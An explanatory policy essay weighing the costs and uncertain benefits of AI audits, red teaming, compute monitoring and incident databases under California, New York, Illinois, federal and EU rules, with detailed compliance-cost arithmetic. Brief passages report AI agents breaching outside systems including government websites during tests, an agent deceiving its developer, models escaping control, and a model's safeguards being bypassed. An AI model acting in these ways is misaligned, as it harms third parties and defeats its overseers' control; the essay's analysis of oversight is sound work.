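# Weighing the costs and uncertain benefits of proposed AI governance measures

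## What is being weighed, and why is it hard?

AI governance measures are rules and practices meant to make companies build and use artificial intelligence safely. Audits, red teaming, compute monitoring and incident databases recur in current laws and proposals. All four require money and staff time, which an analyst can trace fairly well, but it is much harder to establish how much they improve safety. Economists and regulators usually approach such choices through cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's total costs and benefits to society, in money where possible, relative to what would happen without it.

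Illinois faced a choice of this kind in May 2026, when its legislators considered Senate Bill 315. The bill regulates frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its main new requirement was that the largest of these companies hire an independent auditor every year. Both chambers passed the bill almost unanimously, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first US state to mandate such audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

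Before that vote, a legislator could have roughly estimated the cost of an audit by adding the auditors' fees to the cost of the developer's staff time. They could not have estimated the benefit this way, because no state had required these audits before and nobody could compare accidents at audited and unaudited developers. A yes vote could still have been sensible, but there was no measured effect to support it. Auditors were also scarce. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), warned that financial auditors may lack AI expertise and that safety researchers may lack audit experience. The audit duty starts only in 2028, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the interval as time to build the expertise needed for the audits.

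### The four measures

In an audit, an independent outsider checks a developer's safety claims and practices using non-public information. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that sign off on a corporation's books. The comparison fits Illinois, where the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. Much of that compliance consists of following a safety framework the developer wrote itself, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

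Red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or do harm in order to find weaknesses before others do. A tester might pose as a poisoner and try to coax instructions out of a chatbot. Another might put an AI agent, a system that can run programs and take other actions on its own, inside a mock company network to see whether it breaks out. State law leaves most of this testing to developers. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither law explicitly mandates specific tests. Testing can also do damage. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

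Compute monitoring means tracking who holds or uses large amounts of AI computing power, through reports, customer checks or features of the chips. It is possible in principle because frontier training requires so much computation. The usual legal threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. Few organisations can assemble that much hardware, and they cannot easily hide it. The three state frontier laws use the threshold to define whom they cover, but they set up no tracking of chips or data centres, and developers count their own operations.

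An incident database is a record of harms and near misses involving AI, compiled from mandatory or voluntary reports. In California's version, as Gluck describes it, developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, giving the date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. The office then sends the governor and legislature an anonymised report each year, so outsiders see only a summary while the state keeps the underlying cases.

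### Which rules are law

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois share a template. All three target "catastrophic risk", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

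| Law or bill | Status | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds | Much the same, plus registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds | Much the same, plus an annual audit |
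| California SB 813 | Law; the governor signed it on 9 September 2026 | Organisations that verify AI systems | Criteria for state recognition; no general duty to hire a verifier |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the US House | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Annual audits in both higher tiers; continuing outside assessment in the top one |
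| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue; a "large" tier above $500 million | Transparency rules, licensed auditors, federal control of model regulation |
| EU AI Act | In force; Commission enforcement for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; for systemic-risk models also red teaming and incident reports |

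New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AB 1405, the companion to California's SB 813, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that a California-specific regime would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing.

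The federal entries are less settled. The FRONTIER Act turns one part of the Great American AI Act draft into a separate bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. In the next Congress, any such bill could also face a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

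The choice of threshold determines which developers bear compliance costs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer enters the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The federal bill would cover a young laboratory that earns $60 million a year and spends billions on training, but the Illinois audit requirement would not, because the laboratory's revenue is below $500 million.

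### The arithmetic of a comparison

The costs and benefits of a measure are judged against a baseline of what would happen without it, including what companies would do voluntarily. For Illinois's SB 315, that baseline already included California's law, and New York's was on its way. Latham & Watkins therefore expects SB 315 to require no significant new spending from prepared developers for more than a year. The overlap also reduces the benefit, since repeating in Illinois a duty that companies already meet in California makes nobody safer. The baseline changes the assessment even more for the FRONTIER Act, because the bill aims to displace the three state frontier laws. It should therefore be compared with those laws rather than with an unregulated industry.

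Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident would cost $1 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If audits lowered the chance to 0.8 percent, the expected loss would fall to $8 million, and the audits would be worth $2 million a year before anyone subtracted their cost. In general,

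net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

where p₀ is the probability of the accident under the baseline, p₁ the probability with the measure in place, L the loss and C the measure's full cost. C includes compliance cost, which is what regulated organisations spend to obey, and indirect costs such as delayed products.

This reasoning has already entered draft legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. The FRONTIER Act keeps a shorter version of this benchmark. An assessor who applied the benchmark literally would have to estimate probabilities that are themselves in dispute.

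Deaths are given a monetary value using the value of a statistical life, the amount that policymakers treat as worth spending to prevent one death, which is about $10 million in the United States. The figure comes from how people trade money against small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, 50 deaths amount to $500 million. The state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 50 victims or $1 billion in property damage, which implicitly values each victim at about $20 million, even though a serious injury also counts.

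Discounting converts future gains and losses into present values, because money in hand can earn a return. Preventing a $1 billion loss ten years from now is worth about $744 million today at 3 percent a year and $508 million at 7 percent. US agencies have long used both rates. Audit fees start in the first year, so a high rate makes measures look worse when their benefits come much later. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within two or three years has much less reason to care which rate the analyst picks.

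All of this works best for known risk. A motor insurer cannot tell which driver will crash, but it can calculate how many will from millions of past policies. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the list of possible outcomes. If a measure removes a fifth of the risk of the $1 billion accident discussed earlier, it is worth $2 million a year to an expert who puts the annual chance of the accident at 1 percent, but only $20,000 to one who puts it at 0.01 percent. Averaging the two estimates does not show which expert is right.

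### Where the method strains

Catastrophes are too rare for us to estimate their rate reliably by counting them. If disasters strike at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). The chance of three years without a disaster is 74 percent if the true rate is one per decade and 99.7 percent if it is one per thousand years, so three quiet years barely help to choose between the two rates. They also could not show that audits work, because halving the once-a-decade rate would raise the chance of three quiet years only from 74 to 86 percent.

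Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so an analyst might count those instead. But according to Wiley Rein, New York's law makes loss of control over a model reportable only when it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into an outside system and hurt nobody, the incident could go unreported, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased risk. The federal proposals drop the injury condition for loss of control, which would give analysts more incidents to count. It would still be unclear how well such incidents predict a catastrophe.

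The technology also changes while the evidence is being gathered. An Illinois auditor will examine models in 2028 that did not exist when the legislators voted, and a finding about red teaming on one generation of models may not hold for the next. The thresholds that determine which models a law covers can also become outdated. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the criticism that compute thresholds may miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise its thresholds by rule, which would spare smaller developers but would not bring those models under the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandated transparency because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the pace of change. That is a reasonable argument about what form a rule should take, but it does not reduce the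 uncertainty about how large the benefit would be.

Voluntary practice makes the baseline even harder to establish. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and on the 29th leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. If a developer would have paid for 70 percent of an audit anyway, the mandate adds only 30 percent of the cost and only the remaining improvement. But nobody observes that 70 percent. Companies may drop a voluntary practice when competition intensifies, in which case the mandate's contribution is to keep it going. They may also have adopted the practice because they expected a law. Corporate support is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that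 would require independent audits of AI models*. That could mean the company expects audits to be cheap, expects them to change little, or wants its rivals to face them as well.

Finally, all four measures mainly produce information, which prevents harm only if someone acts on it. If an audit has a 60 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw, the developer or the state then acts half the time, and the remedy works in 70 percent of those cases, the audit removes 21 percent of the danger from such flaws (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7). Even an audit that found every flaw would remove only 35 percent if the response did not improve. The weakest step may be measurement itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed one developer's policy blueprint, found that most of what such a regime would need to function, including measurement methods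 and assessor institutions, "has yet to be built".

The consequences of a bad report also differ between laws. Illinois relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. The FRONTIER Act would go further and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The same audit finding could therefore be far more useful under the federal bill than in Illinois, if the Secretary were willing to use that power.

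## How is the cost of complying estimated?

Compliance cost is the part of a measure's full cost that analysts can estimate most directly. They usually start by listing the tasks that a rule creates, such as writing a report or changing a website, and judging how many hours each will take. Multiplying the hours by an hourly wage gives a cost per firm, and multiplying that by the number of firms the rule covers gives a total:

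compliance cost = hours per firm × hourly wage × number of firms

Analysts also include outside fees and equipment. They calculate the cost separately for the first year and for later years, because setting up a procedure takes longer than repeating it. They count only the work that the rule adds to the baseline.

California's assessment of its new privacy rules shows each of these steps. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, August 2024) estimated the cost of draft rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law. The draft required many businesses to assess the risks of handling personal information, to undergo cybersecurity audits, and to let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions about them. Most of these businesses are not AI companies, but the duties to assess, document and report resemble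 those in AI laws.

### Hours, wages and firms

Behnke and colleagues estimated the cost of risk assessments from the wages of the people who would do the work. In California, office staff earned an average of $25.91 an hour, compliance officers $42.67 and lawyers $100.61, for an overall average of $56.40. Industry sources suggested 120 hours of work per firm, which brought the first-year cost to $6,768 per firm. If the rule covered 13,082 firms, the total would be about $89 million.

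A complete risk assessment takes much longer than 120 hours. Behnke and colleagues say it typically takes months and involves several employees. However, they reasoned that existing law already required businesses to know how they use personal data and to consider the harm to consumers, so they attributed only the organising and recording to the new rule. If businesses were not already doing the earlier work, they will probably have to spend far more than $6,768.

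The wage estimate is also uncertain. The economists could not tell how the work would divide among the three occupations, so they gave each equal weight. If lawyers did half of it and the other two groups a quarter each, the rate would be $67.45 an hour and the cost per firm $8,094. Wages also exclude benefits and office costs. Adding an illustrative 40 percent for those would raise the original $6,768 to $9,475.

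Other simplifications affect the estimate in opposite directions. Some firms will need several risk assessments, but the estimate does not adjust for this, on the view that the first one accounts for most of the cost. This lowers the total. The estimate also subtracts nothing for firms that already carry out similar assessments under European or Colorado law, which raises it.

The estimate of hours for automated decisions is based on less evidence. Behnke and colleagues assumed that for a business to comply, someone would need to work four to six hours a day for 60 working days, or about a quarter of a year. That makes 240 to 360 hours, or $21,874 to $32,810 at a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour. They based the figure on their "own understanding" of what the rule added and on what experts had told them about the other rules. For both provisions, they estimated that each later year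 would cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first, with the cost falling over time.

### How many firms does the rule cover?

Nobody knew how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law would have these two duties, so Behnke and colleagues tried three possible shares and used the average as their main estimate. The table uses the midpoint of 300 hours for automated decisions, which reproduces their average.

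| Share of businesses covered | Number of firms | Risk assessments, first year | Automated decisions, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million | $1,431 million |
| Average of the three | about 30,524 | $207 million | $835 million |

The total quadruples from the first row to the third although the cost per firm stays the same. The number of firms covered mattered just as much when the California Privacy Protection Agency later narrowed the rules. It limited the automated-decision duties to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* estimated that only 10 percent of businesses, or 5,233 firms, would have to comply. At 300 hours each, those firms would spend $143 million in the first year,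 83 percent less than the original $835 million. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported the same 83 percent saving, so the fall in coverage is enough to account for all of it. The 10 percent figure came from the agency's own knowledge of how businesses use such technology, and the cost would double if the true share were 20 percent.

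Costs per firm vary as well. For the cybersecurity audits, which made up the largest part of the total cost, Behnke and colleagues divided firms by revenue. They expected a business with less than $100 million in revenue to use its own staff for 750 hours at $75 an hour, or $56,250. They expected a business with more than $1 billion to hire a leading auditor for 1,250 hours at $290 an hour, or $362,500. The smaller firm would pay a larger share of its revenue, 0.11 percent for a company with $50 million in revenue compared with 0.007 percent for one with $5 billion.

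The choice of baseline can also greatly change the estimated cost of audits. Behnke and colleagues had applied a 30 percent reduction for firms that already assessed their security against a recognised framework, and they thought only a tenth of the smallest firms did so. In the final version, the agency applied the reduction to every firm, arguing that existing law already required reasonable security and that all businesses should therefore be using such a framework. It also cut the hours by 25 percent because it had dropped some of the audit requirements. For a small firm without a framework, the two changes together reduce the estimate from $56,250 to about $29,500. The cut in hours reflects less work, but the change of baseline saves the firm nothing because it only attributes part of the cost to an older law instead of the new rule.

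With all its revisions, the California Privacy Protection Agency lowered the estimated ten-year cost of its package of CCPA regulations from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts a typical business's first-year cost between $6,058 and $65,312, a more than tenfold range that an average would hide. The rules have applied since 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025), but many businesses have until the end of 2027 to finish their first risk assessments, so it is too early to compare the forecast with what they spend.

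### Checking a ten-year total

Rinehart (2025) gave much larger totals for the same draft rules in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, a March 2025 paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He converted the official estimates into ten-year costs, discounted at 2 percent a year, and arrived at $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions.

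These totals are about ten times too high. The official first-year cost of risk assessments was $207 million, followed by $31 million to $62 million in each later year. At 2 percent, nine yearly payments of $1 starting a year from now are worth $8.16 today. The ten-year cost is therefore:

- low: $207 million + 8.16 × $31 million ≈ $0.46 billion
- high: $207 million + 8.16 × $62 million ≈ $0.71 billion

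For automated decisions, the first year cost $835 million and each later year $125 million to $250 million.

| Provision | Ten-year cost from the official inputs | Rinehart's published total |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | $0.46–0.71 billion | $4.4–7 billion |
| Automated decisions | $1.9–2.9 billion | $18–28 billion |

The likely cause is double counting. At the low end, ten years of risk-assessment costs add up to $486 million before discounting. Charging that whole sum in each of the ten years and then discounting gives $4.4 billion, the figure Rinehart published. The same procedure reproduces his other three totals to the nearest billion.

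The agency's own figures confirm that there was an error. It estimated that the entire original package, including the expensive cybersecurity audits, would cost $9.725 billion over ten years, but Rinehart's totals for just two parts of the package add up to between $22 billion and $35 billion. For the final, narrower rules, the agency estimated $621 million for risk assessments and $448 million for automated decisions.

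Rinehart also objected to averaging the three coverage scenarios and preferred to assume that every business would eventually have to comply. That assumption gives a defensible upper bound, though the draft applied the duties only to businesses whose activities met certain conditions. If every business had to comply, the two provisions would cost about $4 billion to $6 billion over ten years after correcting the arithmetic. Rinehart's published figures for that scenario total roughly $39 billion to $61 billion.

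### Asking language models to fill in the hours

The number of hours is usually the hardest input to find. Rinehart asked three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to the California rules and estimate the hours needed in the first year and each later year. He did the same for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department had proposed. A version of the article reposted on the forum LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, lists six conversations, one per chatbot for each set of rules.

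| Hours per firm | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |

Rinehart concluded that official estimates might be systematically too low. The table only partly supports this, because ChatGPT's first-year ranges start below the official figures. More fundamentally, the two columns may measure different things. The official 120 hours exclude work that existing law already requires, and Rinehart's description of his prompt doesn't indicate that he asked the chatbots to exclude it too. A chatbot's estimate of 400 hours for a complete risk assessment could therefore be consistent with the official figure.

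Rinehart also compared the costs in dollars, and reported that the hours estimated by Claude and Grok implied risk-assessment costs ten times the official ones. But his figure for the chatbots assumed that all 52,326 businesses would comply, while the official figure used the average of the three scenarios. If both figures assume that every business complies, the chatbots' costs are about six times the official ones.

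Language models are trained on a great deal of text about compliance, so they can quickly draft a list of tasks, which may include some that an official analyst missed. They can also help identify official estimates that deserve a second look. Claude and Grok estimated that each later year of risk assessments would take around 40 percent of the first year's hours, compared with the official 15 to 30 percent, and an agency could check this with a few dozen firms. But no company had yet complied, so there were no timesheets to base the chatbots' estimates on. Agreement between the chatbots is also weak evidence, because they were trained on much of the same material. A better test would be to have them estimate the hours for older rules whose real costs were recorded, and count how often they were right. Rinehart himself calls the estimates "heroic" and treats them as a gut check.

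### What the hours imply for New York's RAISE Act

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used a similar method on an early version of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers. The chatbots' estimates of compliance time ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He described the first-year burden as effectively the work of a full-time employee.

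Rinehart gave these figures in hours. The table converts them to dollars using the lawyer's wage and a leading auditor's fee, both from California's assessment, and a deliberately high rate of $1,000 an hour. It also compares the first-year cost with $500 million, the annual revenue above which a company becomes a "large frontier developer" under the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

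| Hourly rate | First-year cost | Share of $500 million | Cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.61 | $108,000–283,000 | 0.02–0.06% | $28,000–161,000 |
| $290 | $310,000–815,000 | 0.06–0.16% | $81,000–464,000 |
| $1,000 | $1.1–2.8 million | 0.2–0.6% | $280,000–1.6 million |

The share would be smaller still for any company well above the threshold. But the estimates do not fit the amended law exactly. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendments as a substantial overhaul. An earlier text from the New York State Senate identified large developers partly by whether they had spent more than $100 million on computing, where the amended law uses revenue. The version Rinehart gave the chatbots required regular third-party audits. The amended law does not require an annual audit, but large developers must send the state a summary, by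 default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also file a disclosure statement every two years.

*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, which a user generated with Claude and posted online, gives a rough idea of how much of the work came from audits. It breaks the early bill into eight groups of tasks and estimates that dealing with auditors takes 300 to 400 hours in the first year, about 15 percent of the work listed. However, its reported totals don't match the sums of its tasks. The first-year tasks add up to between 1,900 and 2,600 hours, but the reported total is 2,100 to 2,800. For later years, the tasks add up to at most 1,115 hours, but the reported total is 1,200 to 1,600. Dollar figures based on the reported totals would repeat these errors.

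The estimate of staff hours leaves out some costs. Under the amended law, large developers must share the expenses of the state office that administers it. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally (both figures are invented), each would owe $500,000, which is more than all the staff time would cost at a lawyer's wage. The task list includes writing safety protocols and recording test results, but not the computing power and specialist labour needed to run the tests. That spending belongs in the estimate only if the developer would not have tested its models anyway.

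The industry's total cost is small because the law covers few companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), businesses that only use other companies' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. If ten large developers each spent $815,000 in the first year, the total would be about $8 million. Each would pay about 120 times as much as a California business doing a risk assessment, but their combined spending would be about 4 percent of the $207 million that California's economists estimated for those assessments.

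### Cost as a share of investment

An older estimate for Europe expressed compliance cost as a share of the investment in a model. In December 2023, while EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* examined the European Parliament's proposed duties for general-purpose models. The think tank chose the Parliament's text because it was the strictest under discussion. It estimated that compliance would cost 1.34 percent of the investment for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and 0.07 percent for one trained with 10²⁶. US state laws now use the higher figure, 10²⁶ operations, as their threshold.

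For the smaller model, the bill came to about €824,000:

- €362,500 for five additional staff working on internal evaluations for three months
- €101,162 for outside evaluators
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

For the larger model, The Future Society assumed longer internal evaluations and more expensive outside ones, which raised the total cost of compliance to about €1.4 million. Investment in the model rose much faster, from €61 million to almost €2 billion, so the assumed cost of compliance fell as a percentage of investment. Evaluation costs probably grow faster than the estimate assumes, because a more capable model can do harm in more ways and testers have more to check.

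The Future Society's estimate of the compliance share is also lower because it counts the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware as part of the investment. Hardware made up 97 percent of the investment in the larger model, but a company can use the same hardware to train several models. Spreading the price over four models would raise the compliance share from 0.07 to about 0.26 percent, which is still low. The Future Society guessed the price of outside evaluation from other regulated industries, because academics and non-profit groups were doing most of this work at the time and there was no normal market rate.

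The Future Society used its results to recommend stricter binding rules, while Rinehart used his to warn against the RAISE Act. The Future Society estimated the cost per model in Europe and Rinehart the cost per company in New York, but both put the direct cost of compliance between about a hundred thousand and a few million dollars or euros. They disagree mostly about whether such rules make anyone safer, which estimates of compliance hours don't measure.

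### Do official estimates run high or low?

Businesses often complain that governments underestimate the cost of rules, as trade associations did about the Commerce Department's reporting proposal. In California, Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, reviewed the privacy assessment at the request of the California Chamber of Commerce and predicted a substantial net loss for businesses, consumers and governments. Companies know their own operations better than an agency does, but they benefit if a rule they dislike looks expensive. An agency, in turn, wants its own proposal to look affordable.

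The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, made a broader check in 2018. Rinehart reports that the GAO reviewed 200 official estimates of the time that federal paperwork takes. In 76 of them, the agency had not converted the hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the personal judgement of their staff, and internal reviews missed large mistakes. Official estimates can therefore be badly wrong in either direction. The findings do not establish that the errors usually go one way, so they give no reason to routinely double or halve every official figure.

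It makes more sense to test how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. For California's rules, even a modest error about coverage matters, because each additional tenth of the state's covered businesses adds about $143 million to the first-year cost of the automated-decision duties as first drafted. An error matters much less for New York's law. If the highest estimate of 2,810 hours were too low by a factor of ten, the first-year cost at $290 an hour would be about $8.1 million, or 1.6 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. A company that size would notice the expense but could pay it.

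## Which costs do compliance estimates leave out?

Compliance estimates leave out the costs to users who wait longer for a better product, small developers who give up, and courts and hospitals that have to follow the rule themselves. These indirect costs can be much larger than the compliance costs, though analysts have measured few of them. The estimates also leave out some side benefits.

### Delayed releases

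A rule can delay a release because the company needs more time for tests, documents or legal advice, or because it launches in easier markets first. The best evidence comes from Europe. GovAI, a research organisation, found that companies had delayed or blocked 11 percent of advanced language model releases there compared with the United States. Markeviciute (2026), who reported the finding, attributed the delays to data protection rules. But GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no case of a company delaying or withholding a public model in either market in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that developers now have more mature compliance departments and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies. If that is right, unclear rules caused much of the earlier delay, which fell as companies and regulators gained experience.

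Models can be late or missing for reasons other than compliance work. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide in 2026 because someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards of one of them. That model had been released to the public three days earlier. Some European officials also consider a delay tolerable. Commissioner Věra Jourová, quoted by the think tank CEPA, said companies could still introduce new technologies in Europe, perhaps one or two months or half a year later.

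An analyst needs a dollar value for the delay to judge whether half a year is tolerable. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 American users, asking whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated from the answers that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, of $172 billion a year. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the surplus had reached $183 billion a year, or about $15.25 billion a month, by July 2026.

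A delayed release costs users much less than that, because they keep the older models and lose only the improvement. The example below estimates the cost of delaying one new model by a month in the United States.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus from all generative AI | $15.25 billion a month | Stanford's July 2026 estimate |
| Share of that surplus from people who would use the new model | 20% | Invented |
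| Extra value the model gives them | 5% | Invented |
| Length of the delay | 1 month | Invented |
| Chance that the rule delays a given release | 10% | Invented |

If the delay happens, users lose $15.25 billion × 0.20 × 0.05 = $152.5 million. With a 10 percent chance of delay, the expected loss is about $15 million per release, almost 19 times the $815,000 that a large developer might spend complying with New York's RAISE Act in the first year. A six-month delay would cost users $915 million.

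The 5 percent improvement is the weakest assumption. Value per user rose 27 percent between July 2025 and March 2026, but it fell slightly over the next four months even though companies released new models. If the improvement were 1 percent, the one-month delay would cost $30.5 million. People who can switch to an equally good rival model would lose even less.

The survey figure is uncertain too. Respondents didn't actually have to give up a chatbot. The median user would have accepted only about $11, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. If 12 percent of users do value access that highly, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. The surplus also excludes gains to businesses and any harm that AI causes. If the developer used the extra month to repair a dangerous flaw, preventing the resulting accident would count as a benefit of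 the rule.

### Products that never appear

In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Joshua Levine argues more broadly that regulation has an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever someone gives up by choosing something else. He says the short-run cost is lost output and the long-run cost is products that nobody develops. He thinks the greatest danger is slower adoption of AI across the economy, because a technology with so many uses could raise productivity almost everywhere.

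As evidence of AI's potential economic benefit, he cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that it could raise global GDP by 2 to 10 percent within a few years. For the effect of regulation, he compares the United States with the European Union. The seven largest American technology companies were worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and in 2023 American start-ups attracted 165 percent more venture capital than European ones. He also notes that state legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, though fewer than 100 became law.

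None of this gives the cost of a particular rule. Europe also has less venture capital, more languages and more fragmented markets, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation. Growth forecasts also vary widely. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI will raise US GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, that is $450 billion a year. A rule that prevented a thousandth of that gain would cost $450 million a year, and one that prevented a tenth would cost $45 billion. Levine's argument therefore depends on what fraction a rule would prevent, which he does not estimate. He accepts that broad rules on how people use AI cost more than narrow ones, so his case is stronger against a law covering every automated decision than against an audit of a few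 frontier developers.

A rule can cut off alternatives, as happened with nuclear power. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, recount that researchers were exploring dozens of reactor types in the 1950s. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either safety or efficiency. A law that prescribed one method of testing AI could do similar damage if developers stopped looking for better methods. Bryan and Teodoridis also warn that companies that bear no liability for harm may race to release unsafe products. They would restrict developers in advance only to prevent specific, foreseeable harms, and otherwise rely mostly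 on liability.

### Small developers and overlapping state rules

Compliance costs can also weaken competition because they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Levine argues that Europe's data protection law burdened start-ups while established companies could afford the lawyers, and that incumbents may lobby for complicated audits to keep competitors out. The usual remedy is a revenue threshold like the one in the state frontier laws.

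A law that covers everyone who makes a certain kind of tool may leave users with no one to supply it. The Judicial Council of California (2025), which makes policy for the state's courts, raised this concern when it opposed Assembly Bill 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. The tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial come from universities, non-profit groups and state government. The council said these developers had neither the money nor the financial motive to comply, so the courts could lose the tools altogether.

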